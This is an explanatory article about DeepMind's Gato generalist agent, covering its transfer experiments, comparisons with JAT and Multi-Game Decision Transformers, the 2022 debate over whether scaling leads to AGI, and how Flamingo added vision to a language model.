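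JAT covers 157 control tasks in four domains: Atari, BabyAI, Meta-World and MuJoCo, a set of simulated bodies. It also trained on text and captioned images. It differs from Gato mainly in how it packs the sequence. Each observation takes up one position, whatever its size, as does each action. The context window therefore covers 19 times as many timesteps as Gato's on Atari, and more than 25 times as many on Meta-World.

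JAT also uses no demonstration prompts. Each observation includes the latest reward, which can help the network identify the task. Gallouédec and colleagues tested how much the rewards mattered on ten Meta-World tasks, which all use the same arm and sensors. Without prompts or rewards, the network still reached 97.6% of the expert score, so it could usually identify the task from the starting positions. This casts some doubt on how often Gato needed its prompts to tell tasks apart.

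Across all the control tasks, JAT reached 65.8% of expert score. This is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so that a few extreme scores can't distort it. By the same measure, JAT scored 99.0% on BabyAI, 84.8% on MuJoCo, 65.5% on Meta-World and only 14.1% on Atari. In Breakout it averaged 8.8 points, compared with 703 for its expert. It still beat the average human in 21 of the 57 Atari games, because many of the experts were so far above human level that a small fraction of their score was enough.

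For the comparison with Gato, Gallouédec and colleagues used ordinary averages:

| Domain | JAT | Gato |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| BabyAI | 86.2% | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 62.8% | 87.0% |

The JAT team advises great caution with these numbers. They didn't have the random and expert scores that DeepMind had used, so they estimated the random scores and used their own experts' scores. They also trained JAT on 39 BabyAI levels, while Gato trained on 46, and the seven missing levels were probably easy. Gato's 87% average on Meta-World is especially hard to reconcile with DeepMind's own counts. If only 3 of 45 tasks scored above 90% and 10 scored 80% or below, the average could reach 87% only if nearly every task scored at the top of its range or a few scored far above 100%.

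With that caveat, JAT, a much smaller network, did about as well on Atari as Gato when each is compared with its own teachers. This makes it less likely that Gato's size was the whole reason for its poor Atari scores, although JAT also saw a longer stretch of the game at once, which may have made up for some of the difference in size.

JAT's Atari teachers also show how much a weak teacher can limit an imitator. In Asterix, the teacher averaged about 3,700 points, while R2D2, a strong reinforcement-learning agent from 2019, had scored about 999,000. A perfect copy of the teacher would get about 0.4% of R2D2's score but still be rated at 100% of the teacher's score. In Bowling, the teacher did slightly worse than random play, so a score relative to the teacher is meaningless there.

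Gallouédec and colleagues also tested a choice that DeepMind had left unexamined. Gato's training ignores errors in predicting observations, whereas JAT learns to predict the next observation as well as the next action, using the combined loss

Loss = κ · (observation loss) + (1 − κ) · (action loss).

The team tried several values of κ on six tasks, including Pong and a simulated four-legged walker. The network averaged 94.5% of expert score with no observation loss and 99.1% with κ = 0.005. At κ = 0.5, predicting observations seemed to interfere with learning to act. Prediction may help the network choose actions by forcing it to learn how the environment works. The gain is fairly convincing for these six tasks, but the team chose the best κ on the same tasks, and the average score was already high without the observation loss. It is unknown whether the change would have helped Gato on hundreds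 of harder tasks.

JAT's text was even weaker than Gato's. It was mostly grammatical and usually on topic, but it had almost no content. Given "My favorite book is", JAT continued with "a book by the author of the book."

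## Did learning one task help Gato with another?

Learning one task sometimes helped Gato with another, mostly when the two were closely related. Earlier training on simulated bodies and robot arms helped it learn similar tasks from few examples. Earlier training didn't help it learn a new Atari game, and training on text did little to help with control tasks.

### Why a single network needs transfer

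A separate network for each of Gato's 604 tasks, plus a short program that picks the right one, could do everything Gato can, and each network could be as good as the original expert. A single set of weights is an improvement only if learning one task makes the network better at another or lets it learn a new task from less data.

Fitting many tasks into one network isn't evidence that learning one helped with another. Gato's 1.18 billion parameters, divided equally among its 604 tasks, come to about 2 million each, more than a whole Double DQN network for one Atari game. Gato could therefore, in principle, have stored its skills separately. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise treats transfer to an unseen game as an additional test that a shared policy must pass.

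Gato's architecture did better at Atari when trained only on Atari, which suggests that learning other tasks didn't help Gato with those it had already trained on. DeepMind tested new tasks separately.

### Four held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks from the pretraining set, then fine-tuned networks on each task. In cartpole swing-up, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. In assembly, a simulated robot arm fits a ring over a peg. In the DeepMind Lab task, the agent must collect green apples before gold ones. The fourth task is the Atari game Boxing.

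They compared four starting points:

- **All data:** the full pretraining set, minus the four tasks.
- **Same domain only:** for Boxing, for example, just the other Atari games.
- **No control data:** only text and images.
- **From scratch:** random weights, with no pretraining.

Each starting point required training a new network, so the team used the 364-million-parameter version to save computation. They fine-tuned it on between 1 and 1,000 good episodes and repeated this with three random selections of episodes.

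| Held-out task | Input includes images? | What worked best | Text and images alone, compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | No | All data | No benefit |
| Assembly | No | All data, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Collecting apples | Yes | Same domain, with no gain from adding the rest | Better |
| Boxing | Yes | No pretraining | Apparently worse |

Cartpole and assembly provide the paper's best evidence that data from one domain can help in another. On both tasks, pretraining on all the data beat pretraining on data from the same domain alone. For assembly, the advantage was small but appeared at every number of episodes. But this doesn't show that Atari or photo captions helped a robot arm. Some of the gain may have come from similar tasks, because the full pretraining set also contained other simulated robots and versions of the DM Control Suite with altered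 body sizes and joint stiffness, which Reed and colleagues list as separate domains.

The apple task is a weak test of transfer between domains. Pretraining on other DeepMind Lab levels already brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, so data from other domains had almost no room to improve the score. Pretraining on text and images alone still beat starting from random weights. Reed and colleagues suggest that DeepMind Lab's scenes look natural enough for a network to reuse what it learned from photographs.

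In Boxing, the network that started with random weights seemed to do better than all three pretrained ones, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier work that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the visuals, controls and strategies all differ. These differences would explain why pretraining didn't help, but not why it seemed to hurt. What a network learns from other games may be harder to undo than random weights are to train.

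Four tasks are a small sample, and one Atari game can't represent the whole collection. Oliver Sourbut made this objection in *Gato's Generalisation* (2022), a devil's advocate post, and asked for tests on more held-out tasks. The scoring was also generous. DeepMind tested each network every 100 steps of fine-tuning, averaged the results over 50 attempts and reported the highest average. This raised the scores for every starting point above what a user could expect from stopping at an arbitrary step.

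### New shapes and a new goal for the robot arm

DeepMind also fine-tuned the full-size Gato to stack the five groups of shapes that it hadn't seen in pretraining. With 10 episodes, a little over three minutes of robot time, Gato matched the expert that had recorded the demonstrations. With 100 or 1,000 episodes, it did better than the expert, but with 5,000 it was back to around the expert's level.

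The expert was not very hard to match, because it had trained on other shapes. DeepMind also changed the method for this test by giving the network each episode's score, much as Decision Transformer does, instead of keeping only successful stacks. The scores let an imitator tell good attempts from bad ones. Even so, adapting to new shapes from 10 episodes is impressive and would save a laboratory a lot of time.

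Larger networks needed fewer episodes to adapt. In simulation, the 1.18-billion-parameter network adapted best, and the 79-million-parameter network was clearly worse than the other two. The middle network got worse when it had only one episode to learn from, because it fitted that episode too closely. But all three had trained on stacking during pretraining, so the comparison shows that a larger network is better at adapting a familiar skill, not that it benefits more from unrelated data.

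In a harder test, DeepMind wanted Gato to stack the blue block on the green one, although every stacking episode in pretraining had put red on blue. People used a 3D mouse to record 500 demonstrations on the real arm, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes. The team also took 10% of the fine-tuning samples from simulated demonstrations because this improved the results.

Gato succeeded in 60% of its attempts. A network trained from scratch on blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. This network usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes put it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack. Pretraining therefore helped a great deal, and Gato wasn't limited to repeating the exact task in its recordings.

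This gain most likely came from practice at stacking, rather than from Atari or text. In an appendix, Reed and colleagues report an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of the training data to see which ones matter. The network pretrained only on stacking did best overall. It matched a reinforcement-learning agent used for comparison after one episode of fine-tuning, and did better after more. Adding all of Gato's other tasks made the network worse at learning to stack the new shapes.

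A network pretrained only on the DM Control Suite beat the one pretrained on the full dataset, both before fine-tuning and after extensive fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues infer that Gato may not use what it learned from text when it adapts to robot tasks.

DeepMind ran these ablations in simulation, with the 364-million-parameter network and the usual goal of stacking red on blue, so they are indirect evidence about the 60% result, which came from the full-size network on a real arm. The missing comparison is with a network of Gato's size, pretrained only on red-on-blue stacking and then fine-tuned on the same 500 blue-on-green demonstrations. That network might have done as well as Gato, or better.

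### Demonstrations in the prompt

GPT-3's in-context learning suggested a quicker way to take on new tasks than fine-tuning. A generalist agent with the same ability could start playing a new game after one demonstration.

In early tests on new environments, prompting Gato with a demonstration didn't significantly improve its performance compared with using no prompt. Reed and colleagues also tried different kinds of prompt, and all of them gave very similar performance.

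Reed and colleagues blame the short context window, which is probably part of the reason. But much more of a demonstration fits in the window when a task has no images, and they don't report whether prompting worked better on those tasks. Another possible reason is that Gato's training never required it to learn a new task from a prompt. Each training prompt came from a task that Gato was also learning through its weights, so it only needed to recognize the task.

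### The "drive full of models" objection

A machine-learning practitioner on the forum LessWrong compared Gato to a cloud drive full of separate models, where prompting is like choosing a file. On this view, DeepMind had shown that one network could absorb the skills of many experts, which is called distillation, but not that the combined network could do much more than the experts could separately.

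The practical version of the objection is that Gato may not be worth the extra training. DeepMind first had to train most of its experts. Someone with a new task could instead fine-tune the expert for the most similar old task, without training Gato at all. They could also pretrain a network on only a group of related tasks, which the critic expected to work best. The stacking ablation supports that view.

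Sourbut similarly argued that Gato was no more general than the collection of experts behind it, and guessed that the network recognizes each domain from the format of its tokens, then mostly handles the domains separately. Gato's internal activity is at least compatible with this guess. Reed and colleagues recorded that activity halfway through the network for 11 tasks and plotted it in two dimensions. Sequences from the same task formed clusters, with tasks from the same domain close together. Web pages with images overlapped with plain text, while tasks that involved actions formed their own clusters.

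These clusters don't prove that the skills are separate, since a network that shares most of its computations across tasks would still have to tell them apart. Sourbut proposed testing how early in the network one can identify the task, and looking for activity that switches between tasks. A more direct test would be to disable parts of the network that matter for one task and measure which other tasks Gato then does worse on.

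Defenders replied that an expert isn't always available to fine-tune. Its owner may have deleted it and kept only the recordings, or the expert may be a person. It may also depend on information that is unavailable in normal use, as the BabyAI bot does. An imitator can then be useful even without transfer between tasks. But this is an argument for learning from recordings, and a separate imitator for each task would have the same advantage.

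The defenders' more important reply was that they expected little transfer from a small network trained on only a few hundred tasks, and more from larger networks with more varied training. Gwern, a writer on AI, argued in a comment on *DeepMind's generalist AI Gato*, an introduction for non-specialists, that Gato was too small to show the abilities seen in larger models and that DeepMind's tests weren't designed to reveal them. The critic accepted that transfer might improve with size, which left the question of whether adding unrelated tasks would ever be a better use of computation than training on more of the related ones.

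Gato's results couldn't settle whether learning one task helped it with another. DeepMind tested three sizes of the model on familiar tasks and on stacking, but compared the four kinds of pretraining at only one size. A falling loss would not have been enough either, because Reed and colleagues found that how well a network predicted held-out data was a poor guide to its performance on the held-out tasks.

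Oriol Vinyals said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022 that scaling up might let training on internet text and Atari games help each other, but "that moment we didn't quite see". Vinyals also thought the training data might need more context. The network received Atari screens with no explanation, and a sentence saying that a game was about to start might help it connect the game with the text in its training data.

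### Did other Atari games help?

Google Research got a more encouraging result for Atari in the same year. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network with 200 million parameters on recordings of 41 games, then fine-tuned it on five others: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner.

The recordings came from DQN agents at every stage of learning, and Lee and colleagues kept the bad play as well as the good. Their network predicts the return still to come, then an action to go with it. During play, the software favours high returns by adding a bonus to the log-probability of each possible return R:

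log P(R) + κ · (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low).

Here κ = 10, and returns range from R_low = −20 to R_high = 100. Compared with a return of 40, a return of 100 gets an extra 10 × 60/120 = 5, which multiplies its relative probability by e⁵, or about 148. The software will still rarely choose a return of 100 if the network assigns it almost no probability at that point in the game. The chosen target is therefore high but plausible, and the network then picks an action to match it.

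On the 41 training games, the network reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games. The recordings averaged 101%. The network also beat a version trained by plain behaviour cloning in 31 of the games. Specialists trained on single games still did better, so there was no sign that sharing weights improved on training for each game separately.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained Decision Transformer on 1% of the available recordings for each of the five new games. It got the best results in all five. Larger versions did better than smaller ones, which supports the argument that transfer grows with size, at least between games.

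Lee and colleagues compared the pretrained Decision Transformer on new games with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a different method that learns from recorded rewards, trained from scratch. They did not train a Decision Transformer from scratch on those games, so the gap reflects both the benefit of pretraining and the difference in method. Pretrained CQL also beat CQL trained from scratch, which is better evidence that the other games helped.

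This doesn't directly contradict Gato's failure on Boxing. Lee and colleagues tested five games rather than one, and every game used the same image format and 18 actions. They chose the new games to represent types such as mazes and shooting games, so some of the 41 training games were probably similar. They cautioned that their results might not extend beyond Atari. Their network trained on no text, photographs or robot data, so the results aren't evidence about transfer between domains as different as Gato's.

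### Variety and interference in later studies

Variety can matter more than the amount of data. In *Making Universal Policies Universal*, Hoepner, Kuric and van Hoof (2025) tested BabyAI agents with different sets of moves. One couldn't turn left, for example, while another could move diagonally. When each agent learned by imitation from its own small dataset, it found the right object among distractors 50% of the time on average. A single network trained on the combined data of six agents raised this to 81%.

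That network succeeded only about 3% of the time with agents it hadn't trained on. Hoepner and colleagues also built a system in which a shared network predicts the next few observations and a small network for each agent works out the moves. This system succeeded about half the time with new agents. When they spread the same amount of training data over 6,595 kinds of agent instead of six, the success rate rose to 91%. This supports the defenders' hope that more varied training would produce more transfer, although all of these agents operated in the same simple grid world.

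Training one agent on many Atari games still brings both gains and losses. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trained a single agent, ScaleZero, on 26 games and compared it with 26 agents that each learned one game. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. The paper attributes the gain to shared knowledge, such as how objects move, and the lower median mainly to a few unusual or hard-to-explore games, including Private Eye. But a few bad results usually change a median little, so interference between games may have been more widespread.

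*Gym-V* (2026) found that broad training on visual tasks usually improved performance on other kinds of task, while narrow training could reduce it. Training on geometry problems gave the smallest total gains and lowered some other scores. Among games that took several turns, training on one did little for most others. Training on FrozenLake, where the player crosses a frozen lake without falling in, hurt performance at the number puzzle 2048. The paper suggests this happens because a model can learn a default strategy that works in one task but is wrong in the next.

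Pretraining can help at first but limit later performance. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested this with a critic, a network that estimates how well a robot's possible actions will turn out. In new scenes and with new objects, a critic pretrained on 64 tasks initially gave a much higher success rate than one that started from random weights. The second critic caught up after one more round of training and then overtook the pretrained one. The paper suggests that pretraining may have left the network less able to learn. The same problem could explain Gato's result on Boxing, but neither study tested the cause.

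## Why did some say AGI was now a matter of scale, and what were they told?

Two days after DeepMind published Gato, Nando de Freitas, who had overseen the project, wrote that progress towards artificial general intelligence was "all about scale now". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Critics answered that Gato was unreliable and couldn't learn new things by itself, and that making networks larger wouldn't supply some of the ideas essential to AGI. The two sides often argued about different claims, and Gato's results are good evidence on only some of them.

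### The exchange of May 2022

The argument started on 13 May 2022 with Tristan Greene's column in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI*. Greene called Gato arguably the most impressive all-in-one system yet, but compared it to a games console that stores 600 games. Greene thought the first problem on the way to AGI was building an AI that could learn new things without training, and that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had solved it.

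Greene also quoted the researcher Mike Cook, who thought Gato's range looked more surprising than it was. To Cook, switching between writing text and controlling a robot wasn't so different from GPT-3 telling English from Python code, even though the two tasks seem very different to people. Gato couldn't also make a cup of tea or easily learn another fifty tasks, though outsiders might assume it could.

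De Freitas replied on Twitter the next day: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the rest of the thread, which The Next Web reprinted, De Freitas wanted models that were bigger, but also safer, more efficient and faster at producing output, with "smarter memory, more modalities, INNOVATIVE DATA". (Modalities are kinds of input and output, such as sound or video.) "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI", De Freitas wrote, giving one example of useful research, a network design called S4 that handles long sequences. Gato was limited in this respect because its window held only 1,024 tokens.

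In the thread, de Freitas also praised Sutton's bitter lesson, which he considered sweet, and dismissed "philosophy about symbols". He wrote that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating symbols. Greene was not persuaded, and now feared that AGI was decades or perhaps centuries away.

The remark about symbols was bound to provoke Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic rules as well as neural networks. A rule such as "put X on Y" works for any two objects, so someone who understands it doesn't have to learn each pair separately. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022), Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that size alone wouldn't be enough.

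Marcus's main evidence was the errors that large models made. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut riding a horse but struggled with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Gato showed the same mixture of impressive ability and failure to understand. Marcus accepted that scaling might still work, but pointed out that critics had documented such errors since 1988 and that the errors had persisted despite enormous increases in data and model size. He also had support from inside DeepMind, where the researcher Murray Shanahan saw "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation.

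Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joined the debate on 17 May. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports that LeCun rejected the term AGI, because even humans are specialized, and preferred "human-level AI". He considered Gato and similar models "some" progress towards it, but thought scaling was necessary and not sufficient: "We have a number of obstacles to clear, and we don't know how." Machines still had to learn how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and to predict the effects of their actions and plan by breaking a task into parts.

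### Three different claims

People on both sides ran together three claims:

- Gato is close to AGI.
- Enlarging Gato, with more data of the same kind, will lead to AGI.
- Enlarging neural networks in general will lead to AGI.

Someone can deny that Gato is close to AGI and still expect a much larger Gato to get there. They might also expect some other large network to succeed, even if they think Gato's training method is a dead end.

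De Freitas's thread never mentioned Gato and reads most naturally as a claim about large neural networks in general. Reed and colleagues had predicted only that scaling up their approach would produce a useful general-purpose agent, a more modest version of the claim about enlarging Gato. Greene mostly attacked the idea that Gato was close to AGI, then drew conclusions about the whole field. Marcus and LeCun argued against the claim about networks in general, which is the hardest of the three claims to test with Gato.

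### Was Gato close to AGI?

A few people thought Gato was already an AGI. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, someone asked whether it would be fair to call Gato an AGI, though not a superintelligent one, and another commenter answered, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI." The best argument for this view is that generality comes in degrees. Gato can act in hundreds of games and simulations, control a real robot arm and hold a conversation, which is a wide range even if it does many of these things badly.

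But Gato was clearly nowhere near AGI. It had learned all of those skills from recordings. A demonstration in the prompt didn't help it with new environments, so it normally needed fine-tuning to learn a new task. It also had no built-in way to simulate actions before choosing one. *Gato's Generalisation* expressed doubt that the network contained any general core for strategy or planning, and said that most of the Gato paper's authors would probably agree.

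Greene's comparison to a games console is still a little unfair to Gato, because a console can't learn to stack unfamiliar shapes from ten examples, as Gato did. "Without training" is also too strict a test for AGI, because people need practice too. A better test would be how much practice a system needs for a task unlike any it has done before. *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a 2022 commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took a sensible middle position. It described one large network doing the work of 600 small ones as of little interest, but the signs that Gato might generalize to new tasks as fascinating.

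Part of the disagreement was about what AGI is. The software writer Kevlin Henney asked in *Scaling False Peaks* (2022) whether AGI is just AI that does N tasks, for a large enough N. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, came fairly close to this view two months after Gato's release, when he proposed testing AI on thousands or even millions of tasks to cover the whole range of human thought. By that measure, Gato's 604 tasks were a start. Henney suspected that an AI given more tasks might learn only those tasks, and not how to handle new ones.

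### Would a larger Gato have got there?

The strongest argument for enlarging Gato was that DeepMind had used so little computing power to train it. Lennart Heim estimated that renting that power would have cost about $49,000, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time. He calculated that PaLM's budget would have paid for a Gato 106 times larger, with about 125 billion parameters. In DeepMind's tests, each larger version of Gato had performed better than the last. Researchers had also struggled for years to train one network on many Atari games, but DeepMind had trained Gato on Atari games and hundreds of other tasks without any special method to keep the tasks separate.

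This argument is good evidence that a larger Gato would have performed better, but some people overstated it. Henney, though a sceptic, wrote that learning Space Invaders doesn't interfere with holding a conversation, and a LessWrong commenter was impressed that new tasks didn't reduce performance on old ones. In DeepMind's own comparison, however, a network trained only on Atari games did much better at them than Gato. A larger network might well have closed that gap, but nobody had shown it.

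Money was probably a smaller obstacle than data. Heim's figure relies on DeepMind's Chinchilla study of March 2022, which found that a language model makes the best use of computation with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. For 125 billion parameters, that comes to

20 × 125 billion = 2.5 trillion tokens,

almost five times as many as Gato trained on. DeepMind could have recorded more episodes from its existing simulators, but 100,000 games of Breakout don't contain much that 20,000 lack. Widening the range of tasks would have required new simulators and new experts. It also isn't clear that a rule measured on text applies to recordings of robots and games.

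The non-technical introduction *DeepMind's generalist AI Gato* pointed out that even with enough data, imitation would still have limited a larger Gato to roughly the level of its teachers. A commenter on LessWrong added that most of the intelligence a larger Gato gained would come from the demonstrations. The commenter expected it to keep improving steadily but eventually be outperformed by methods that experiment and plan for themselves.

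That seems the most convincing criticism of simply enlarging Gato. It depends only on other ways of training large networks making better use of the same computation, so it could be right even if there were no limit on what those networks can do.

The robot experiments provide a small, imperfect test of Marcus's point about symbols. After learning to stack red blocks on blue ones, Gato needed hundreds of new demonstrations to stack blue on green. If it had learned the general rule "put X on Y", the new task should have been easy. But the robot version of Gato received no written instructions, so it couldn't know which blocks to stack until it saw new examples. To test for a general rule, DeepMind would have had to train a network with instructions such as "put the red block on the blue one", then change the colours.

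### Would larger networks in general get there?

Gato provides little evidence about neural networks in general, because DeepMind tested only three small versions of one design. The better arguments were based on language models.

The blogger Scott Alexander gave one of the clearest defences of scaling in a reply to Marcus in June 2022. GPT-2, with about a billion parameters, failed many of Marcus's reasoning questions, and GPT-3 failed fewer with about 100 times as many parameters. Alexander guessed that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion, or 1,000 times as many as GPT-3, though he called the guess irresponsible. He didn't see how Marcus's evidence that current models reasoned badly proved that much larger ones would too.

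Alexander also doubted that silly mistakes show a system lacks some basic mental faculty. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Young children presumably have the same basic mental equipment as adults but use it less well. One child is weak evidence, but the example weakens the argument that if a system makes absurd errors, systems of its kind can never understand.

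Marcus had a good answer to the trend itself: success on some problems doesn't guarantee success on all of them. Later in 2022, he listed three ways scaling might fail. The world might not have enough data or enough computing power, or some important tasks might not improve with size. The example of such a task was a test of implied meaning. A person who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" means no. The best model got 80.6% of such questions right, and for most models, size made almost no difference.

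Henney objected that growth usually requires reorganization. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but it can't become Amazon by using bigger ones. The warning is reasonable, but it is only an analogy, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that language models improved smoothly over a huge range of sizes with little change in design. Henney also misread Gato's 1.2 billion parameters as a sign that AI was learning to do more with less. DeepMind kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time, and this made its language worse.

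LeCun's criticism fits Gato well, since Gato wasn't trained to predict what would happen next in a game or in front of a robot. But that was easier to change than LeCun's list suggests. *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control* (2023) used Gato's architecture to predict the results of actions. The agent uses the model to compare possible plans, takes the first step of the best one, then plans again from what it observes. This hardly solves planning in general, but it shows that Gato lacked foresight because of how DeepMind trained it, not because of a limit inherent in the transformer.

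Even Alexander was not confident that size alone would be enough. He gave a 90% chance that AGI, when it came, would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, and a 66% chance that it would do so without an added symbolic system of the kind Marcus wanted. He gave only a 40% chance that it would need no new paradigm, beyond necessities such as sensors and a longer context window. Many people who argued for scaling in 2022 probably held some version of this view, which is compatible with needing the new ideas LeCun thought were missing.

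### How safety researchers reacted

Reed and colleagues discussed several risks in the paper. People might see a robot as more human than it is and trust it too much. Skills, such as fighting learned from arcade games, might also carry over into the wrong context. They thought the ethics and safety of such transfer might need substantial new research.

This warning is somewhat at odds with the results. Reed and colleagues wanted skills to transfer between tasks, but Gato showed little transfer between very different ones, so in 2022 a robot arm was unlikely to pick up dangerous habits from the game Boxing. The risk would grow if the approach succeeded, because a network that can apply good ideas from a game in a kitchen can also apply bad ones.

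*DeepMind's generalist AI Gato* listed more ordinary risks, such as biased text and physical injury from the robot. DeepMind had filtered out sexually explicit material and put safety measures on its robots, but the paper described few other precautions. According to the introduction, it also wasn't clear who in the United States would be responsible for a system that worked in every sector, because each agency oversees AI in its own.

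Forecasters seemed to take Gato seriously. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, the estimated date for AGI shortly after the announcement was 2035, about a decade earlier than before. The estimate combined 423 predictions and used a fairly demanding definition of AGI, which included passing a Turing test with text, images and sound. The change wasn't all due to Gato, however, because PaLM, DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's image-and-text model Flamingo had all appeared in the previous six weeks.

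Many people who followed AI safety closely weren't surprised. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* wrote that Gato was about what past progress would have led them to expect. They thought people were right to be alarmed but should have been alarmed already, and blamed the timing of the alarm on the paper's attractive title and abstract. Another commenter, who worked in machine learning, wondered whether it still made sense to have children.

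A member of DeepMind's own safety team was much calmer, and pointed out in an online discussion that Gato had room in principle for about 100 million parameters per kind of task. That is plenty for a robot or a game, so the researcher wasn't surprised that everything fitted into one network. The researcher saw no reason to expect dangerous AI sooner because of a combined agent that did worse at most tasks and couldn't do anything new, and expected separate networks that used one another as tools to be more useful for some time. Given how little transfer Gato showed, this was a fair reading of the paper.

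### The larger Gato that never appeared

DeepMind did intend to go further. In July 2022, Demis Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Gato was DeepMind's most general agent so far but "just the beginning". He added that it could be scaled up massively and that "we're in the middle of doing that".

Members of LessWrong tried to predict the result a few months later, in *What will the scaled up GATO look like?* The person who started the discussion and one of the first to reply gave these forecasts:

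| | Author of the post | Early commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50–200 billion (80% confident) | 5–50 billion (75%) |
| Context window | 2–4 times as long | 2–4 times as long |
| Training on other tasks helps with most tasks or games | 75% | 70% |
| Still worse than humans at new Atari games | 80% | 90% |

The author's forecasts were for a model released within four months. For a Gato-like model within two years, the author expected far more, including up to a trillion parameters, video generation, computer use through text commands, and perhaps a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both forecasters expected positive transfer, so a published successor would have usefully tested Gato's main weakness.

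DeepMind seems never to have published one. It did publish smaller projects that reused the design, including the 2023 planning model and RoboCat, an agent for robot arms. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Google said the combined laboratory's first big project would be a series of multimodal models, which became Gemini.

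One LessWrong commenter then wrote, with high confidence, that Gemini would be the scaled-up Gato. This was at best partly right, in that Gemini is also one network trained on several kinds of data. Google's description of the first version listed text, images, sound and video, but did not mention the recorded robot and game control data that made up most of Gato's training.

There is no public account of what happened to the work that Hassabis described. DeepMind may have trained a larger Gato and found it disappointing, stopped halfway, or used what it learned in Gemini. The merger may have changed the plan, since it concentrated people and computing power on Gemini, but that is a guess. De Freitas later left for Microsoft, and Scott Reed, who had led the work on Gato, left for Nvidia.

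### Did events prove the critics right?

In February 2025, Marcus argued in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI despite investments of roughly half a trillion dollars. One example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, which had used 15 times as much computation as its predecessor but still couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. Marcus thought the newer approach of letting a model spend more time reasoning before it answers would help for a while, mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of training data with answers they can check.

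In December 2025, after NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that prominent researchers had finally come to share his view. He again called for ideas from cognitive science and for systems that combine neural networks with symbols.

The evidence from 2025 was more mixed. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Marcus had expected reasoning models to do well in mathematics, but these problems require long, original proofs, and solving them goes well beyond the "mild improvements" he had seen in February.

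Marcus's complaint about reliability was better supported. Reasoning models still made things up in early 2025, and Marcus cited the mathematician Daniel Litt, who had caught OpenAI's Deep Research assistant doing so on a large scale.

It is harder to decide how much of the progress in mathematics counts as scaling. Both companies relied on reinforcement learning and on giving the model more time to reason, so a bigger network wasn't the whole explanation. But these methods also use a lot of computation, and Marcus had himself described extra reasoning time as "a new thing to try to scale".

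If "scale" means only enlarging a network and its training data, Marcus was right that it wouldn't be enough. But de Freitas's list had included memory, efficiency and new kinds of data from the start, as Marcus noted in 2022. The more interesting disagreement was over whether networks would need a built-in symbolic system.

The Olympiad offers a small test of that. In 2024, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard using Lean, a symbolic proof checker, after people translated the problems into Lean's formal language. Marcus could fairly have said that this system partly vindicated him. But the 2025 models read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. For problems of this kind, the networks could evidently handle the symbols themselves, which is closer to what de Freitas predicted than to what Marcus did.

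## Why did frontier AI grow out of language-model pretraining instead?

Frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, probably grew out of language models because text was abundant, covered almost every subject and gave users an easy way to ask for things. Recorded actions had none of these advantages. But DeepMind also used far more computation to train language models than to train Gato, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in capability came from the method.

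Two DeepMind models from spring 2022 come closest to a natural experiment. Gato started from random weights and learned actions, text and images together. Flamingo, published about two weeks earlier, added visual input to a pretrained language model. Both trained on the same collection of 43 million illustrated web pages and on two of the same large sets of captioned images.

### How Flamingo added sight to a language model

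Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) built Flamingo on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained on text alone. They froze all of Chinchilla's parameters, so that further training couldn't change them, and added about 10 billion more.

A separate vision network, also trained beforehand and frozen, turns a photograph into a grid of features. A small new network condenses the grid into 64 vectors, however large the picture. Between some of Chinchilla's layers, Alayrac and colleagues then inserted new layers that let each position in the text draw on those 64 vectors. Roughly, each new layer computes

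output = x + tanh(α) · v,

where x is what the frozen model has computed so far, v is what the new layer takes from the image, and α is a number that training adjusts. It starts at 0, and tanh(0) = 0, so at first Flamingo behaves exactly like Chinchilla. If α reaches 0.5, the layer adds 46% of v. Without this gate, training became unstable and the average score fell by about 4 points.

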